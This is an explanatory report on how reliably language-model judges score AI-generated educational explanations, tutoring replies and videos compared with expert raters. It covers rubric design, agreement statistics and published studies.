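# How reliable are AI models as judges of AI-generated teaching material?

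## How a model scores generated teaching material

An AI judge is a language model prompted to score or compare material, usually another model's output. In education, researchers and developers use judges to assess explanations, feedback to students, lesson plans, animations and short videos. The model or system that produces the material is the generator, and each item that someone might keep, reject or send to a reviewer is a candidate. A judge that takes images or video frames as well as text is a vision-language model (VLM). Anyone who uses a judge has to decide how far its scores can replace those of a teacher or subject specialist.

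People use AI judges because expert time is scarce and expensive. In *Are Video Models Zero-Shot Learners and Reasoners in Education?*, Lee, Ahn and colleagues (2026) had 18 specialists with doctorates or equivalent standing rate five video generators on 215 educational prompts. The specialists had three to five minutes per prompt, and collecting their ratings took about three and a half weeks. Two VLM judges rated most of the same clips in about six hours. Text accumulates even faster. In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026) tested six versions of a small model that coaches dental hygiene students. With 200 test scenarios and seven criteria, each judge had to produce 8,400 scores. Dental hygiene programs already struggle to keep faculty.

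### Where the practice came from

Older automatic measures counted the words that a model's answer shared with a reference text, which is little use for an open question with many good answers. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) made the best-known early attempt at a better measure in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They had GPT-4 choose the better of two chatbots' answers, then compared its choices with those of 58 people, mostly graduate students. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with a human voter 85% of the time, and two human voters agreed with each other 81%. People still cite the paper's headline figure of "over 80% agreement" as general evidence that AI judges work.

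The study is now dated and provides little evidence about teaching. Its 80 questions were general chat tasks, such as writing a travel blog post about Hawaii. Voters chose the answer they preferred, combining accuracy, relevance and creativity into one verdict, and nobody asked them whether a student would understand the material. The 85% agreement rate falls to 66% when ties are counted. Agreement also depended on how unequal the chatbots were, rising from about 70% for closely matched pairs to nearly 100% for badly mismatched ones.

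### Scoring one explanation

Suppose a teacher asks a generator to explain to twelve-year-olds why we have summer. The generator returns this (invented) paragraph:

> Earth's path around the Sun isn't a perfect circle, so for part of the year we're closer to the Sun. The whole planet warms up, just as you do when you step toward a campfire, and that's summer!

The explanation that Earth's distance from the Sun causes the seasons reads well but is wrong. Earth is closest to the Sun in early January, during the northern winter, and if distance were the cause, both hemispheres would have summer at the same time. Seasons are caused by the tilt of Earth's axis, which gives each hemisphere a higher sun and longer days for half the year.

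*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025), a paper critical of using models as judges, describes the general procedure. The judge receives one or more items, the criteria, sometimes a reference answer, and an instruction to score a single item or compare several. It returns a result, and it can also explain the result and suggest improvements. The criteria usually come as a rubric, a written list that describes each score level, which experts can use too. A competent judge might return the following for the summer paragraph.

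| Criterion | Score (1–5) | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 5 | Short sentences, one idea at a time |
| Engagement | 5 | The campfire comparison is familiar and vivid |
| Fit to age | 5 | No unexplained terms |
| Accuracy | 1 | Distance from the Sun does not cause the seasons |

The average is 4 out of 5. A system that kept everything scoring 4 or more would hand this paragraph to a class.

So it matters whether the judge gives one overall score or several separate ones, and how the separate scores are used. *Judging the Judges* (2026), a study of school science units, had GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 score nine rubric items from 0 to 3, with a written rationale and a suggested improvement for each. *See Before You Code* (2026), on educational animations, uses Claude Opus 4.6 to mark content accuracy as pass or fail and to score clarity and engagement from 0 to 100. With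 accuracy required for acceptance, the campfire paragraph fails however charming it is. Specialists working with Lee and colleagues similarly reported that one bad element in a video (pacing, an unreadable label, unfamiliar notation) could spoil an otherwise correct clip.

Separate boxes on the form do not guarantee that the model judges each criterion separately. Chehbouni and colleagues cite work in which judges confused criteria such as fluency and relevance, or followed their own reading of a criterion instead of the one in the prompt. A weaker judge might give the summer paragraph 4 for accuracy because it "correctly links Earth's orbit to temperature." A reviewer who knows the subject can quickly see the mistake from the written reason, but not from the score alone.

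A strong model will say that the tilt causes the seasons if asked directly, but it may still accept a wrong explanation when grading. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 could solve elementary maths problems yet still mark wrong solutions to them as right. They tested it on ten maths questions, showing each pair of answers in both orders, and it accepted an incorrect answer in 14 of 20 trials. Telling it to work out its own answer before grading cut that to 6. Having it solve the problem separately, then including that solution in the grading prompt as a reference, cut it to 3. GPT-4 is a 2023 model, so these numbers can't be assumed to hold for current models, but having the model solve the problem first is still easy enough to do by default.

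For teaching material, the reference can come from an expert. *Evaluating LLMs for Answering Student Questions in Introductory Programming Courses* (2026) gives the judge a specialist's answer and a scale from 0 to 5 based on the core teaching points. A student's bug often has more than one fix, so the rubric accepts a different solution that solves the same problem. Lee and colleagues attach a fuller record to each prompt. Their sample record for a video on the water cycle lists the four stages in order, what must appear on screen, and typical errors such as a missing condensation step. A record for the seasons would list "says that distance from the Sun causes summer" among the errors, so the judge's prompt would include the misconception explicitly.

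The judge may also need information about who the material is for. *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) gives its judge the course requirement and a profile of the intended learner, including what the learner already knows and where the gaps are. An explanation based on the angle of sunlight may suit a sixteen-year-old but confuse a nine-year-old, and without the profile the judge has to guess which of them it is for.

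### One at a time, or two side by side

The methods above score one item at a time. In pairwise scoring, the judge sees two candidates for the same task and says which is better or calls a tie. If the campfire paragraph is paired with a dull but correct one about axial tilt, the judge has to weigh charm against accuracy in a single verdict. A pairwise result doesn't show whether either candidate is good enough. If both wrongly give distance as the cause, the judge can still pick a winner.

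A model judge tells systems apart more reliably when it compares outputs in pairs than when it scores them one by one. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) estimates how much of the difference between systems' scores comes from the systems themselves and how much from the choice of judge and test items. On a coefficient with a maximum of 1, a single judge scoring items one by one could reach only 0.60 to 0.80, however many test items were added. With pairwise comparison in both orders, the ceiling was 0.986.

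Side-by-side comparison also magnifies differences that shouldn't count. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) gave weaker answers irrelevant features that judges tend to like. Pairwise preferences flipped in about 35% of cases, compared with 9% for single-item scores. A campfire analogy that explains nothing is one such feature. This finding doesn't conflict with the earlier result, because comparing answers side by side makes a judge more sensitive to both quality and decoration.

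Comparing candidates in pairs also takes many judgments, since fifty candidates make 1,225 possible pairs. Judges can favor whichever answer comes first, so careful studies run each pair twice with the order swapped and count a win only if the same candidate wins both times.

### What a judge receives of a video

A VLM receives a video as a set of still frames, and researchers have to choose how many. Lee and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-4o eight evenly spaced frames per clip, along with the rubric for that category of prompt. That is one frame per second for an eight-second clip. Eight frames from a one-minute animation would be one every 7.5 seconds, and a caption shown for three seconds would have about a 40% chance of appearing in at least one of them. The judge for *See Before You Code* also receives sampled frames, plus the teaching plan so that it can check whether the planned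 content appears.

*From Content Generation to Learning Support* (2026) splits the video up further. Gemini 2.5 Flash scores each sampled frame separately for layout and visual richness, the software averages those scores, and GPT-4o grades the narration as text. This may be adequate for layout, but it can miss a mismatch between the pictures and the narration. In an animated version of the summer lesson, for example, the narrator could correctly describe the tilt while the picture shows Earth moving closer to the Sun under the word "summer." Every frame could be tidy and the transcript accurate, and no single scoring step would compare the two.

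Some models accept the video file itself, with sound, but this can still involve frame sampling. According to Google's documentation, its Gemini models by default take one frame per second along with the audio track, and fast action may lose detail. Several recent versions also have an "agentic" mode in which the model selects which stretches of picture, sound or transcript to load. This reduces the processing needed for long lectures, but the material the judge examines can vary from one video to the next.

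Gemini 3 Flash scored teaching videos more accurately when it was given the whole video than when it was given only the transcript. Dong and colleagues had it score ten criteria from 1 to 5, some of which depend on the transcript alone and others on the picture or the sound. Its average distance from the reference scores was 0.55 points with the whole video and 1.07 points with only the transcript.

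### Three uses of a score

A school district might want to know which of two generators writes better science explanations. A judge that scores everything half a point too high can still rank them correctly. But its ranking becomes unreliable if it overrates something one generator does more often than the other, such as using campfires as examples. Evidence that a judge is reliable for this purpose would be that it ranks generators in the same order as experts do.

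Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, show how much the match between model and human rankings depends on the judge. They had five recent models judge 4,000 chatbot comparisons that users had voted on. On single comparisons, every judge agreed poorly with the voters, with a median agreement of 0.22 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. This is partly noise, because each comparison had only one person's vote. When they used each judge's verdicts to rank the nine chatbots, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite came close to the human ranking, with a rank correlation of 0.89, while GPT-6 Luna reached only 0.17. The larger Claude Opus 5.5 reached 0.67, so using a bigger model did not ensure a closer match to these voters, who may themselves have been wrong. The study tested chat rather than teaching material, but its results suggest that a judge's errors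 don't always average out.

A publisher might instead want to know what share of a generator's output is fit to use. Uniform leniency doesn't affect a ranking, but it makes this estimate too high. Suppose experts would accept 70 of 100 explanations. If a judge passes those 70 and half of the other 30, the estimate is 85%. If it passes 15 of the 30 bad explanations and fails 15 of the 70 good ones, the errors cancel out and the estimate is exactly 70%, but only by luck. *ANVIL* (2026), a system that generates analogies and videos for lecturers, uses GPT-5.2 to estimate how many of 50 generated analogies would meet a baseline standard. Such an estimate needs expert ratings of a sample of the same kind of output, to measure how often the judge passes bad material and how often it fails good material.

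Neither result helps a teacher decide whether to hand out the summer paragraph. In the example where the judge reported exactly 70%, 15 of the 70 explanations it passed were bad, and the teacher needs to know whether this one is bad. Accepting or rejecting single candidates, including screening them before human review, is the most demanding use of a judge, and a judge with good overall figures can still fail at it. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 score four answers to each of 5,000 chat prompts. Its scores correlated 0.47 with the reference scores, which many teams would find acceptable. Yet picking its top-scored answer each time achieved only 21% of the improvement over random choices that perfect choices would have achieved.

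Most of the 0.47 correlation came from agreement about which prompts drew good answers. Among answers to the same prompt, the correlation was 0.27, and two answers got identical scores about two-thirds of the time. Asking GPT-5 directly which of two answers was better raised the captured improvement from 21% to 61% on a separate set of pairs, some of them deliberately easy. Direct comparison helps someone choosing between drafts, but not someone deciding whether to accept a single draft, who needs to know how the judge's passes and fails compare with an expert's on individual items.

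Checking one AI judge against another may not replace expert review, because both can make the same mistake. In Han and Kim's data, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite each picked the better chatbot in 22 of the 23 pairings where the human votes gave a clear answer. Both got the same pairing wrong, so requiring them to agree did not improve accuracy. DeShong and colleagues use agreement between judges only to narrow the candidates since, they argue, judges with a shared bias can agree and be inaccurate. In the last step of their procedure, which they have not yet carried out, dental hygiene experts grade the coach's responses without seeing any judge's scores.

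## Collecting expert ratings and measuring agreement

Checking an AI judge means having experts score some of the same items and comparing the two sets of scores. Experts' scores also vary, which limits what the comparison can show. Chehbouni and colleagues borrow a distinction from the social sciences between random and systematic error. Random error makes scores differ each time and lowers reliability. Systematic error, such as every rater missing the same misconception, lowers validity. Agreement statistics detect only random error, because raters who all make the same mistake still agree with each other.

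### Getting usable ratings

Raters have to be able to see what is wrong with an item. The campfire paragraph needs someone who knows why the distance explanation fails and someone who has taught twelve-year-olds, though one person may be both. In *Modernizing Ground Truth*, a guide to labeling educational data, Thomas, Borchers and colleagues (2026) doubt that crowd workers with little training can handle judgments that need interpretation. Even experts disagree on such judgments. One may think a hint supports the student well, while another thinks it gives away the answer.

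Training helps raters agree. They practice on items outside the test set, compare scores, and rewrite any rubric wording that led them to disagree. In SciEval, a project on science teaching materials, training raised kappa (explained below) from 0.23 to 0.72, but it doesn't always work so well. *All that Glitters* (Hardy, 2024) analyzed the ratings that 63 observers with a background in maths gave to maths lessons. The observers had passed certification exams and attended biweekly calibration meetings, yet their ratings of the same lessons correlated at only 0.19 to 0.47, depending on the rubric item.

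After training, each rater should score the test items alone. Thomas and colleagues criticize studies that have raters discuss their disagreements until kappa reaches 0.80 and then report that value. Discussion may well improve the final labels, but the reported kappa no longer shows how far two experts would differ on a new item. The first-round scores do show this, so they are worth keeping. Raters also shouldn't see the judge's scores. Thomas and colleagues cite work in which people labeled data less accurately after a model had suggested a wrong label.

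Raters also shouldn't know which generator made an item. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (Morabito, McDonald and colleagues, 2026), 162 people each worked with one of six chatbots. They first read a page that either described the chatbot accurately or presented it as a stronger or weaker model from the same family. Before using it, people who expected a stronger model rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7, compared with 4.79 for people who expected a weaker one. After three tasks the gap was smaller but still present, even though the description had no effect on the quality of the finished work. These were crowd workers giving general impressions, so the effect on teachers with a rubric could be smaller. Still, removing names, logos and telltale file names takes little effort.

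The AI judge and the experts should use the same rubric and scale, but researchers often get this wrong. Chehbouni and colleagues looked at how studies used SummEval, a popular collection of expert-rated news summaries. The experts had scored fluency from 1 to 5, looking at five summaries together. Later studies gave judges other definitions of fluency, or none, and scales such as 1 to 3 or 1 to 100. When a judge and an expert disagree under those conditions, the difference in their instructions may be the cause.

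The test set also needs enough bad items. If 7% of a generator's output is bad, a random sample of 100 will contain about seven bad items, and finding 30 would take a sample of about 430. Adding bad items deliberately takes less work. They can be rejected drafts, output from a weaker generator, or good explanations with a known misconception written in. They should be as well written as the rest, since a judge that rejects gibberish may still pass a fluent explanation that is wrong. Whoever builds the set also has to record how many bad items they added, because agreement on a set that is half bad won't match agreement on the generator's ordinary output.

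### What the statistics measure

Suppose an expert gives four explanations scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4 out of 5, and an AI judge gives them 2, 3, 4 and 5. The judge ranks the explanations in the right order but scores each one a point too high. Common measures of agreement give very different results in this case, from a rank correlation of 1 to an exact agreement rate of 0%.

| Measure | What it describes | Value here |
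|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | How often two raters give the same score | 0% |
| Cohen's kappa | How far exact matches exceed what the raters' own score frequencies would produce by chance | −0.23 |
| Gwet's AC1 | The same, with an estimate of chance that falls when one score dominates | −0.24 |
| Quadratic weighted kappa | How close the scores are, with large gaps penalized most | 0.71 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | How much less raters disagree than they would if all their scores were shuffled among the items | 0.71 |
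| Intraclass correlation | What share of the variation in scores comes from the items | 0.77 |
| Pearson correlation | Whether the scores rise and fall together along a straight line | 1.00 |
| Spearman correlation | Whether the items come out in the same order | 1.00 |

Cohen's kappa and AC1 have the same form:

(p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of items on which the two raters gave the same score, and p_e is the share expected by chance. The result is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. For kappa, p_e comes from multiplying the two raters' frequencies for each score level and adding up the products. If one rater passes 60% of items and the other 70%, they would both pass 42% by chance and both fail 12%, so p_e is 0.54.

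For AC1, p_e is the sum of π(1 − π) over all score levels, divided by the number of levels minus one, where π is the average share of ratings at that level. With only pass and fail, p_e is 2π(1 − π), where π is the average pass rate. It is largest when passes and fails are equally common and shrinks toward zero as the ratings approach all passes or all fails.

Both measures count a small difference as complete disagreement, which is harsh on a five-point scale. Quadratic weighted kappa squares the gap between scores, so a two-point gap counts four times as much as a one-point gap. It then divides the average squared gap by the average expected by chance and subtracts the result from 1. In the example, the two averages are 1 and 3.5, so kappa is 1 − 1/3.5 = 0.71.

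Krippendorff's alpha is also one minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement, but it calculates expected disagreement from everyone's pooled scores. It can handle any number of raters, missing ratings, and both categories and numerical scales, so it is convenient when six teachers have each rated a different part of the test set. The table uses the version for numerical scales.

The intraclass correlation has several versions, and papers don't always state which one they report. The table uses the absolute-agreement version, which counts the judge's extra point as error. The consistency version ignores that point and would give 1.00. There are also separate versions for one rater's scores and for an average over several raters, and the version for averages gives a higher value when there is any real agreement.

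Pearson and Spearman correlations are also unaffected by the judge's extra point, which is fine for ranking generators but not for applying a cutoff. If a score of 4 is a pass, the expert passes one of the four explanations and the judge passes two.

A widely used scale calls a kappa of 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial," and many studies treat 0.80 as the minimum. Thomas and colleagues argue against a fixed threshold because raters should agree much more when counting how often a tutor uses a student's name than when deciding whether the student is confused. One established program certifies classroom observers at 0.6. Thomas and colleagues prefer to use low agreement to find out which criteria or kinds of item the raters disagree on.

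### When nearly everything passes

Good generators produce mostly acceptable material, so pass/fail ratings are often lopsided. Suppose two teachers rate 100 explanations like this:

| | Teacher B passes | Teacher B fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Teacher A passes** | 88 | 5 |
| **Teacher A fails** | 5 | 2 |

They agree on 90 of the 100. Each passes 93%, so for kappa the agreement expected by chance is 0.93² + 0.07² = 0.87, and

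κ = (0.90 − 0.87) / (1 − 0.87) ≈ 0.23

For AC1 the chance term is 2 × 0.93 × 0.07 = 0.13, and

AC1 = (0.90 − 0.13) / (1 − 0.13) ≈ 0.89

Krippendorff's alpha is about 0.24, close to kappa. The same ratings can therefore be reported as poor or excellent agreement, depending on the statistic, and both calculations are correct. Kappa is low because it discounts chance agreement, and two raters who each pass 93% of items would agree most of the time by chance alone. AC1 is high because its formula attributes very little of that agreement to chance.

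For someone who wants to keep bad explanations away from students, kappa gives a more accurate picture here. Between them, the teachers failed 12 explanations, but they both failed only two of those. AC1 can also give a useless judge a high score. A judge that passes all 100 explanations would agree with Teacher A on 93 of them. Its kappa would be 0, but its AC1 would be 0.92, which is higher than the AC1 between the two teachers.

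Lopsided scores alone don't always explain a low kappa or alpha, because raters may also disagree about which items fail. In *How Well Does AI-Generated Feedback Work?*, Coyne, Galvan-Sosa and colleagues (2026) had four experienced teachers rate automated comments on English learners' essays. On whether a comment told the student what to do, 99% to 100% passed and alpha was −0.004, because the teachers marked different comments as failures. On whether the underlying correction was valid, 92% to 98% passed, but alpha was 0.70 because the teachers mostly agreed on which few failed. The teachers who rated *ANVIL*'s analogies also had low alpha and high AC1, so their ratings should be checked to see whether they marked down the same analogies.

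Publishing the full two-by-two table solves most of this, because readers can calculate any agreement statistic from it. Adding bad explanations to the sample also helps. If the teachers had both passed 45 explanations, both failed 45 and split on 10, they would still agree on 90%, and kappa and AC1 would both be 0.80.

### Is human agreement a ceiling?

An AI judge can agree with experts more than the experts agree with each other, although researchers often say this can't be expected. If two teachers' ratings correlate at 0.5, a judge's ratings can correlate with each teacher's at more than 0.5.

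We can treat each teacher's score as an assessment that both teachers share plus that teacher's own noise. If the noise is independent and equally large for both, a correlation of 0.5 between their scores means that half the variance in each teacher's scores comes from the shared assessment. A judge that reproduced the shared assessment perfectly would correlate with either teacher at √0.5, or about 0.71.

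Averaging the two teachers cancels some of the noise. The reliability of an average over k raters who correlate at r is

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

With two raters and r = 0.5, the reliability of their average rating is 1/1.5, or 0.67. The highest correlation a judge could reach with that average is the square root of the reliability, about 0.82. With five teachers and the same r, the reliability would be 0.83 and the limit 0.91.

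The ceiling on a judge's correlation with the average rating is therefore higher than the correlation between two raters, and it rises with more raters. This makes it easy to compare judges and teachers unfairly by accident. If two teachers correlate at 0.5 with each other and a judge correlates at 0.6 with their average, the judge looks better than the teachers. But the judge was compared with an average, which is less noisy than one teacher's ratings. It should be compared with one teacher at a time, as the teachers were. The highest correlation it could have reached with the average is 0.82, so 0.6 leaves plenty of room for improvement.

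Hardy's lesson ratings show that models can exceed human agreement in practice. Hardy trained five small text models on the observers' scores. On all 13 rubric items, the models correlated better with a randomly chosen observer than another observer did. On one item, the observers correlated at 0.30 and the models reached 0.51, just under the 0.55 that the formula allows. Versions of ChatGPT from 2023, which had instructions but no training on the ratings, reached only 0.04 to 0.12 on the four items they scored.

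Some of that success was misleading, however. Two items covered teachers' and students' explanations, but the transcripts Hardy's models read didn't mark who was speaking. When Hardy separated differences between teachers from other sources of variation, the models' scores on both items carried no stable information about the teacher. The scores probably reflected ways of talking that are common in stronger classrooms.

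The calculation above can't detect this, because it treats anything the raters have in common as part of their shared verdict. If all the teachers rate cheerful analogies a little too highly, an AI judge that does the same gets credit for agreeing with them.

### Could a judge replace one of the raters?

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) offers a more direct test of whether the judge represents a group of raters as well as one of the group's own members does. The test needs at least three raters and usually 50 to 100 items.

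It leaves out one rater at a time. Say three teachers give an explanation 4, 4 and 2, and the judge gives it 4. With the third teacher left out, the judge matches both remaining scores and the third teacher matches neither, so the judge wins that item. With the first teacher left out, the judge and that teacher each match one of the two remaining scores. This tie counts as a win for both.

After repeating this for every item, the researcher knows how often the judge did at least as well as each teacher, and how often each teacher did at least as well as the judge. The judge beats a teacher if its rate is significantly higher than the teacher's rate minus an allowance for the judge being cheaper. It passes the whole test if it beats at least half of the teachers, after a correction for making several comparisons at once.

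Whether a judge passes depends heavily on the allowance, so a reported pass means little unless the paper also states the allowance used. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 when the raters are experts, 0.15 for skilled workers such as trained students, and 0.1 for crowd workers, reasoning that experts cost the most to replace. With an allowance of 0.2 and enough items, a judge can pass even if it loses to every teacher somewhat more often than it wins. In their experiments, nearly every judge failed with an allowance below 0.05 and nearly every judge passed above 0.3.

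Six models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, were tested on ten sets of human ratings. On nine of the sets, at least one model passed with some form of prompt. The exception was MT-Bench, the set of chat questions behind the "over 80% agreement" figure. Results also differed between criteria within a set. On photographs of skin lesions, the models passed on color but did poorly on asymmetry and irregular borders. A judge of teaching material might likewise pass on clarity and fail on accuracy, so each criterion needs its own test.

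Lopsided scores are a problem for this test too. Raters gave the SummEval summaries the top score of 5 for factual consistency 89% of the time. A judge that always answered 5 would pass, because it would tie with the left-out rater on almost every item. Mistral 7B passed on that criterion because it also gave mostly 5s, even though its scores had an overall correlation of only 0.12 with the raters'. Calderon and colleagues propose giving more weight to items with rare scores. They also warn that a judge can pass by outperforming careless raters, and ask researchers to report how well the raters agreed.

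Schools with only one expert can use a version that compares the judge with non-experts to see which comes closer to the expert's scores. For instance, a physics teacher could score 50 explanations and find out whether the judge or a colleague from another department is the better substitute.

### Repeatable scores can be wrong

A judge can give the same item different scores on different runs, so researchers often run it several times and report how consistent its scores were. *Validating AI-generated classroom observations* (2026) compared this consistency with accuracy, measured against reference scores that certified experts had agreed on. Eight models each scored 12 videos of primary school lessons ten times on every element of a World Bank rubric, producing 8,618 ratings. The more consistent models didn't necessarily match the experts better, and the models that did match them better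 often varied more between runs. The videos showed human teaching, but the point isn't specific to classrooms. A judge that gives the campfire paragraph 5 for accuracy on all ten runs is perfectly consistent but wrong each time. Averaging repeated runs reduces random variation but doesn't correct an error that every run shares.

In *Large Language Models as Evaluators in Education* (2025), five people and five models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, judged short feedback messages to children. The people agreed well on whether a message was correct and whether it revealed the answer. They agreed less on whether it diagnosed the child's misunderstanding and whether it was encouraging, two criteria on which the models' judgments also tended to change between runs. Running a model judge five times before hiring experts might therefore be a cheap way to find rubric wording that needs work.

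### What an expert rating stands for

This report has so far treated expert ratings as the standard for AI judges to match. Teachers collect these ratings because it is harder to observe whether the material helps anyone learn.

Coyne and colleagues compared teachers' ratings of AI-generated essay comments with students' reactions to the same comments. They gathered 20,255 essay drafts from 1,899 university students in an English course. Three systems built on GPT-4o produced about 145,000 comments on the drafts, and students could mark each comment with a like or a dislike. Four teachers rated 581 of the comments. Students had viewed or reacted to about half of those.

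On a five-point scale, the teachers gave an average of 4.12 to comments that students liked, 4.04 to comments that students viewed without reacting, and 3.83 to comments that students disliked. The differences weren't statistically significant (p = 0.0625), and none of the teachers' yes-or-no criteria was significantly related to likes or dislikes. Coyne and colleagues conclude that teachers and students were responding to different things.

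That may be right, but the evidence is weak. The averages fall in the order one would expect if teachers and students partly agreed. The course produced only 45 dislikes, so the study could easily have missed a modest link between teachers' ratings and students' reactions. Half the students never opened the feedback, and those who reacted were a small, keen minority. Students who explained a dislike complained that the comment was wrong or had highlighted the wrong words, and the teachers were scoring comments on both. The safest reading is that a teacher's rating of a comment is a poor guide to whether a particular student will like it.

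The course had no comparison group and no tests before and after the feedback, so nobody knows whether the comments that teachers preferred or students liked improved the students' English. A student might like a comment because it is easy to act on but learn nothing from it.

*Knowledge without Wisdom* (Hardy and Kim, 2026) includes a measure of student learning, though again for human teaching. Hardy and Kim had 16 models, including DeepSeek-V3.1 and DeepSeek-R1, rate transcripts of fourth- and fifth-grade maths lessons. They compared the ratings with experts' scores and with each teacher's "value added," an estimate of how much more the teacher's students improved over the year than their earlier results predicted. Models that agreed more with the experts were no better at identifying the classes that learned more, and in many cases were worse. When only lessons on which several models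 agreed were counted, the ratings often matched student learning even less well.

These results don't show that expert ratings are worthless, because value added is a noisy estimate for a whole year of teaching, and each model saw part of one lesson, without the video that the experts had watched. The University of Wisconsin–Madison describes similarly mixed results from a study of machine-learning scores for teaching. Some scores were positively associated with students' later maths results, some were negatively associated, and many had no association.

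Matching experts is a sensible goal for accuracy, because an expert can identify a wrong explanation of the seasons, for example, without a trial. An expert's score for engagement or helpfulness is closer to a prediction about students. To check it, researchers need to give the material to some students and not others, then test them all. Thomas and colleagues point to Tutor CoPilot, a system that suggests moves to human tutors, as an example. Its evaluation compared what students learned with tutors who received the suggestions and with tutors who didn't.

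## How well judges match experts on written material

In one study, GPT-4o's scores for tutoring replies correlated at 0.71 with those of experienced tutors. In another, its preferences between human and AI tutors were almost unrelated to those of people with teaching experience. Results for explanations, feedback and lessons vary about as much. Some of this variation comes from the judge model, but much comes from the criterion and how researchers collected the expert ratings.

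### Tutoring replies

In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o score replies to children's maths mistakes from 0 to 10 for usefulness, caring and how human they sounded. If a child says that 6 × 9 + 2 is 99, for example, a tutor could give the right answer, or ask what 6 × 9 is and let the child go on from there. To check GPT-4o's scores, eight people with maths tutoring experience (almost three years on average) rated 40 replies on the same scales. Six of them rated each reply, without knowing whether it came from an expert, a novice or GPT-4o.

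| Criterion | Spearman correlation, GPT-4o and tutors | Pearson correlation, GPT-4o and tutors | Reliability of the tutors' average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.82 |
| Caring | 0.79 | 0.87 | 0.78–0.81 |
| Sounding human | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.58–0.64 |
| Overall | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.77–0.81 |

The tutors' average ratings had a reliability of around 0.8, so a perfect judge could have reached a correlation of about 0.9 with them on both usefulness and caring. GPT-4o came close on caring, with a Pearson correlation of 0.87, but reached only 0.62 on usefulness. The tutors agreed about as well on usefulness as on caring, so noise in their ratings doesn't explain the gap. A more likely reason is that a judge can see warmth in the wording of a reply, such as "Good effort!", but usefulness depends on what the student would do next. Cho and colleagues defined a useful reply as one that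 leads students to find and fix their own mistake instead of handing them the answer.

Still, a correlation of 0.62 is no worse than we would expect from another tutor. A reliability of 0.82 for six raters implies that any two of them correlate at about 0.43, and that another tutor like them would correlate at about 0.59 with the average of the six. All these figures are rough because 40 replies is a small sample, and the 95% interval around the Spearman correlation for usefulness runs from about 0.27 to 0.73.

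Cho and colleagues used the judge in a larger experiment and found that GPT-4o wrote better replies with advice it had extracted from expert tutors' conversations than with advice that experts had put into words themselves. The clearest gain was in caring, the criterion on which GPT-4o's scores are most trustworthy. Grok 4 Fast's scores for the same replies showed a similar pattern, but only GPT-4o's scores were compared with tutors' scores.

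Pal Chowdhury, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Educators' Perceptions of Large Language Models as Tutors*, again included GPT-4o among the judges but got a very different result. For each of 210 school maths problems, they paired five turns of a human tutor's conversation with five from MWPTutor, a tutoring program built on GPT-4. Thirty-five people hired online, most selected for reported teaching experience, chose the better one in each pair for conciseness, engagement, empathy and scaffolding (helping students solve a problem without solving it for them). Five people judged each pair. GPT-4o, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama 3.1 405B judged every pair in both orders.

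People and models both preferred MWPTutor to the human tutor on average, but by very different margins. On scaffolding, people preferred MWPTutor by 11 percentage points, while GPT-4o preferred it by 69, choosing it in 153 pairs and the human tutor in 9. When asked which tutor seemed more human, GPT-4o chose the program in 137 pairs and the human in 26. Human and model scores for individual pairs hardly correlated.

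Poor agreement among the human raters is part of the explanation. Their kappa was between 0.11 and 0.25, depending on the criterion. But if we treat kappa as the correlation between two raters, a perfect judge could still have had a correlation of roughly 0.6 to 0.8 with the average of five votes, so disagreement among the raters alone wouldn't reduce a good judge's correlation to near zero.

The models also picked the same tutor in nearly every pair, so their verdicts couldn't show which pairs people found close. Cho's 40 replies ranged from novices' attempts to experts' answers, which gave GPT-4o large differences to detect. Pal Chowdhury's pairs always compared the same program with a human tutor, and the human tutors' messages contained typos and missing capitals. The models may have judged the messages by how polished they were, or by how closely the style matched their own.

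People seem to have paid more attention to what happened in the conversation. They found MWPTutor more engaging than the human tutor when it continued from the part of the problem the student had right, and less engaging when it ignored the student's attempt and started again.

The correlation will probably be lower than Cho's 0.71 when a judge screens the output of a single generator. One generator's outputs usually differ from each other less than a novice's reply differs from an expert's, and a narrower range of quality lowers the correlation even if the judge is just as good.

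### Explanations

*EduEVAL-DB* (Irigoyen, Daza and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judges could find specific faults in explanations. Its dataset has 854 short explanations for 139 questions from ScienceQA, a collection of school questions on science, language and social science. Human teachers wrote 139 of the explanations. GPT-5 wrote 695 while playing five kinds of teacher: an exemplary one, one who rambles, one who leaves things out, one who is confidently wrong, and one who explains at too advanced a level for the students. A person wrote the last 20 with a model's help, playing a sarcastic teacher with one-sided opinions.

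The judges checked each of the 715 role-played explanations for each of five risks. The table gives the percentage of wrong answers. The last column shows how a judge would do if it never reported a risk.

| Risk | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned | Never reporting a risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual error | 1.2% | 16.4% | 4.8% | 19.4% |
| Wrong level for the student | 5.4% | 22.0% | 0.3% | 19.4% |
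| Irrelevant material | 21.6% | 22.7% | 6.9% | 19.4% |
| Too little depth | 32.0% | 28.8% | 4.8% | 19.4% |
| Ideological bias | 0.8% | 4.9% | 0.6% | 2.8% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro made about nine mistakes on factual accuracy. Even if all nine were inaccurate explanations that it missed, it caught at least 93% of the 139, so it would probably catch the campfire account of summer. It also did well on level. But it did worse on irrelevant material and lack of depth than a judge that never reports a risk.

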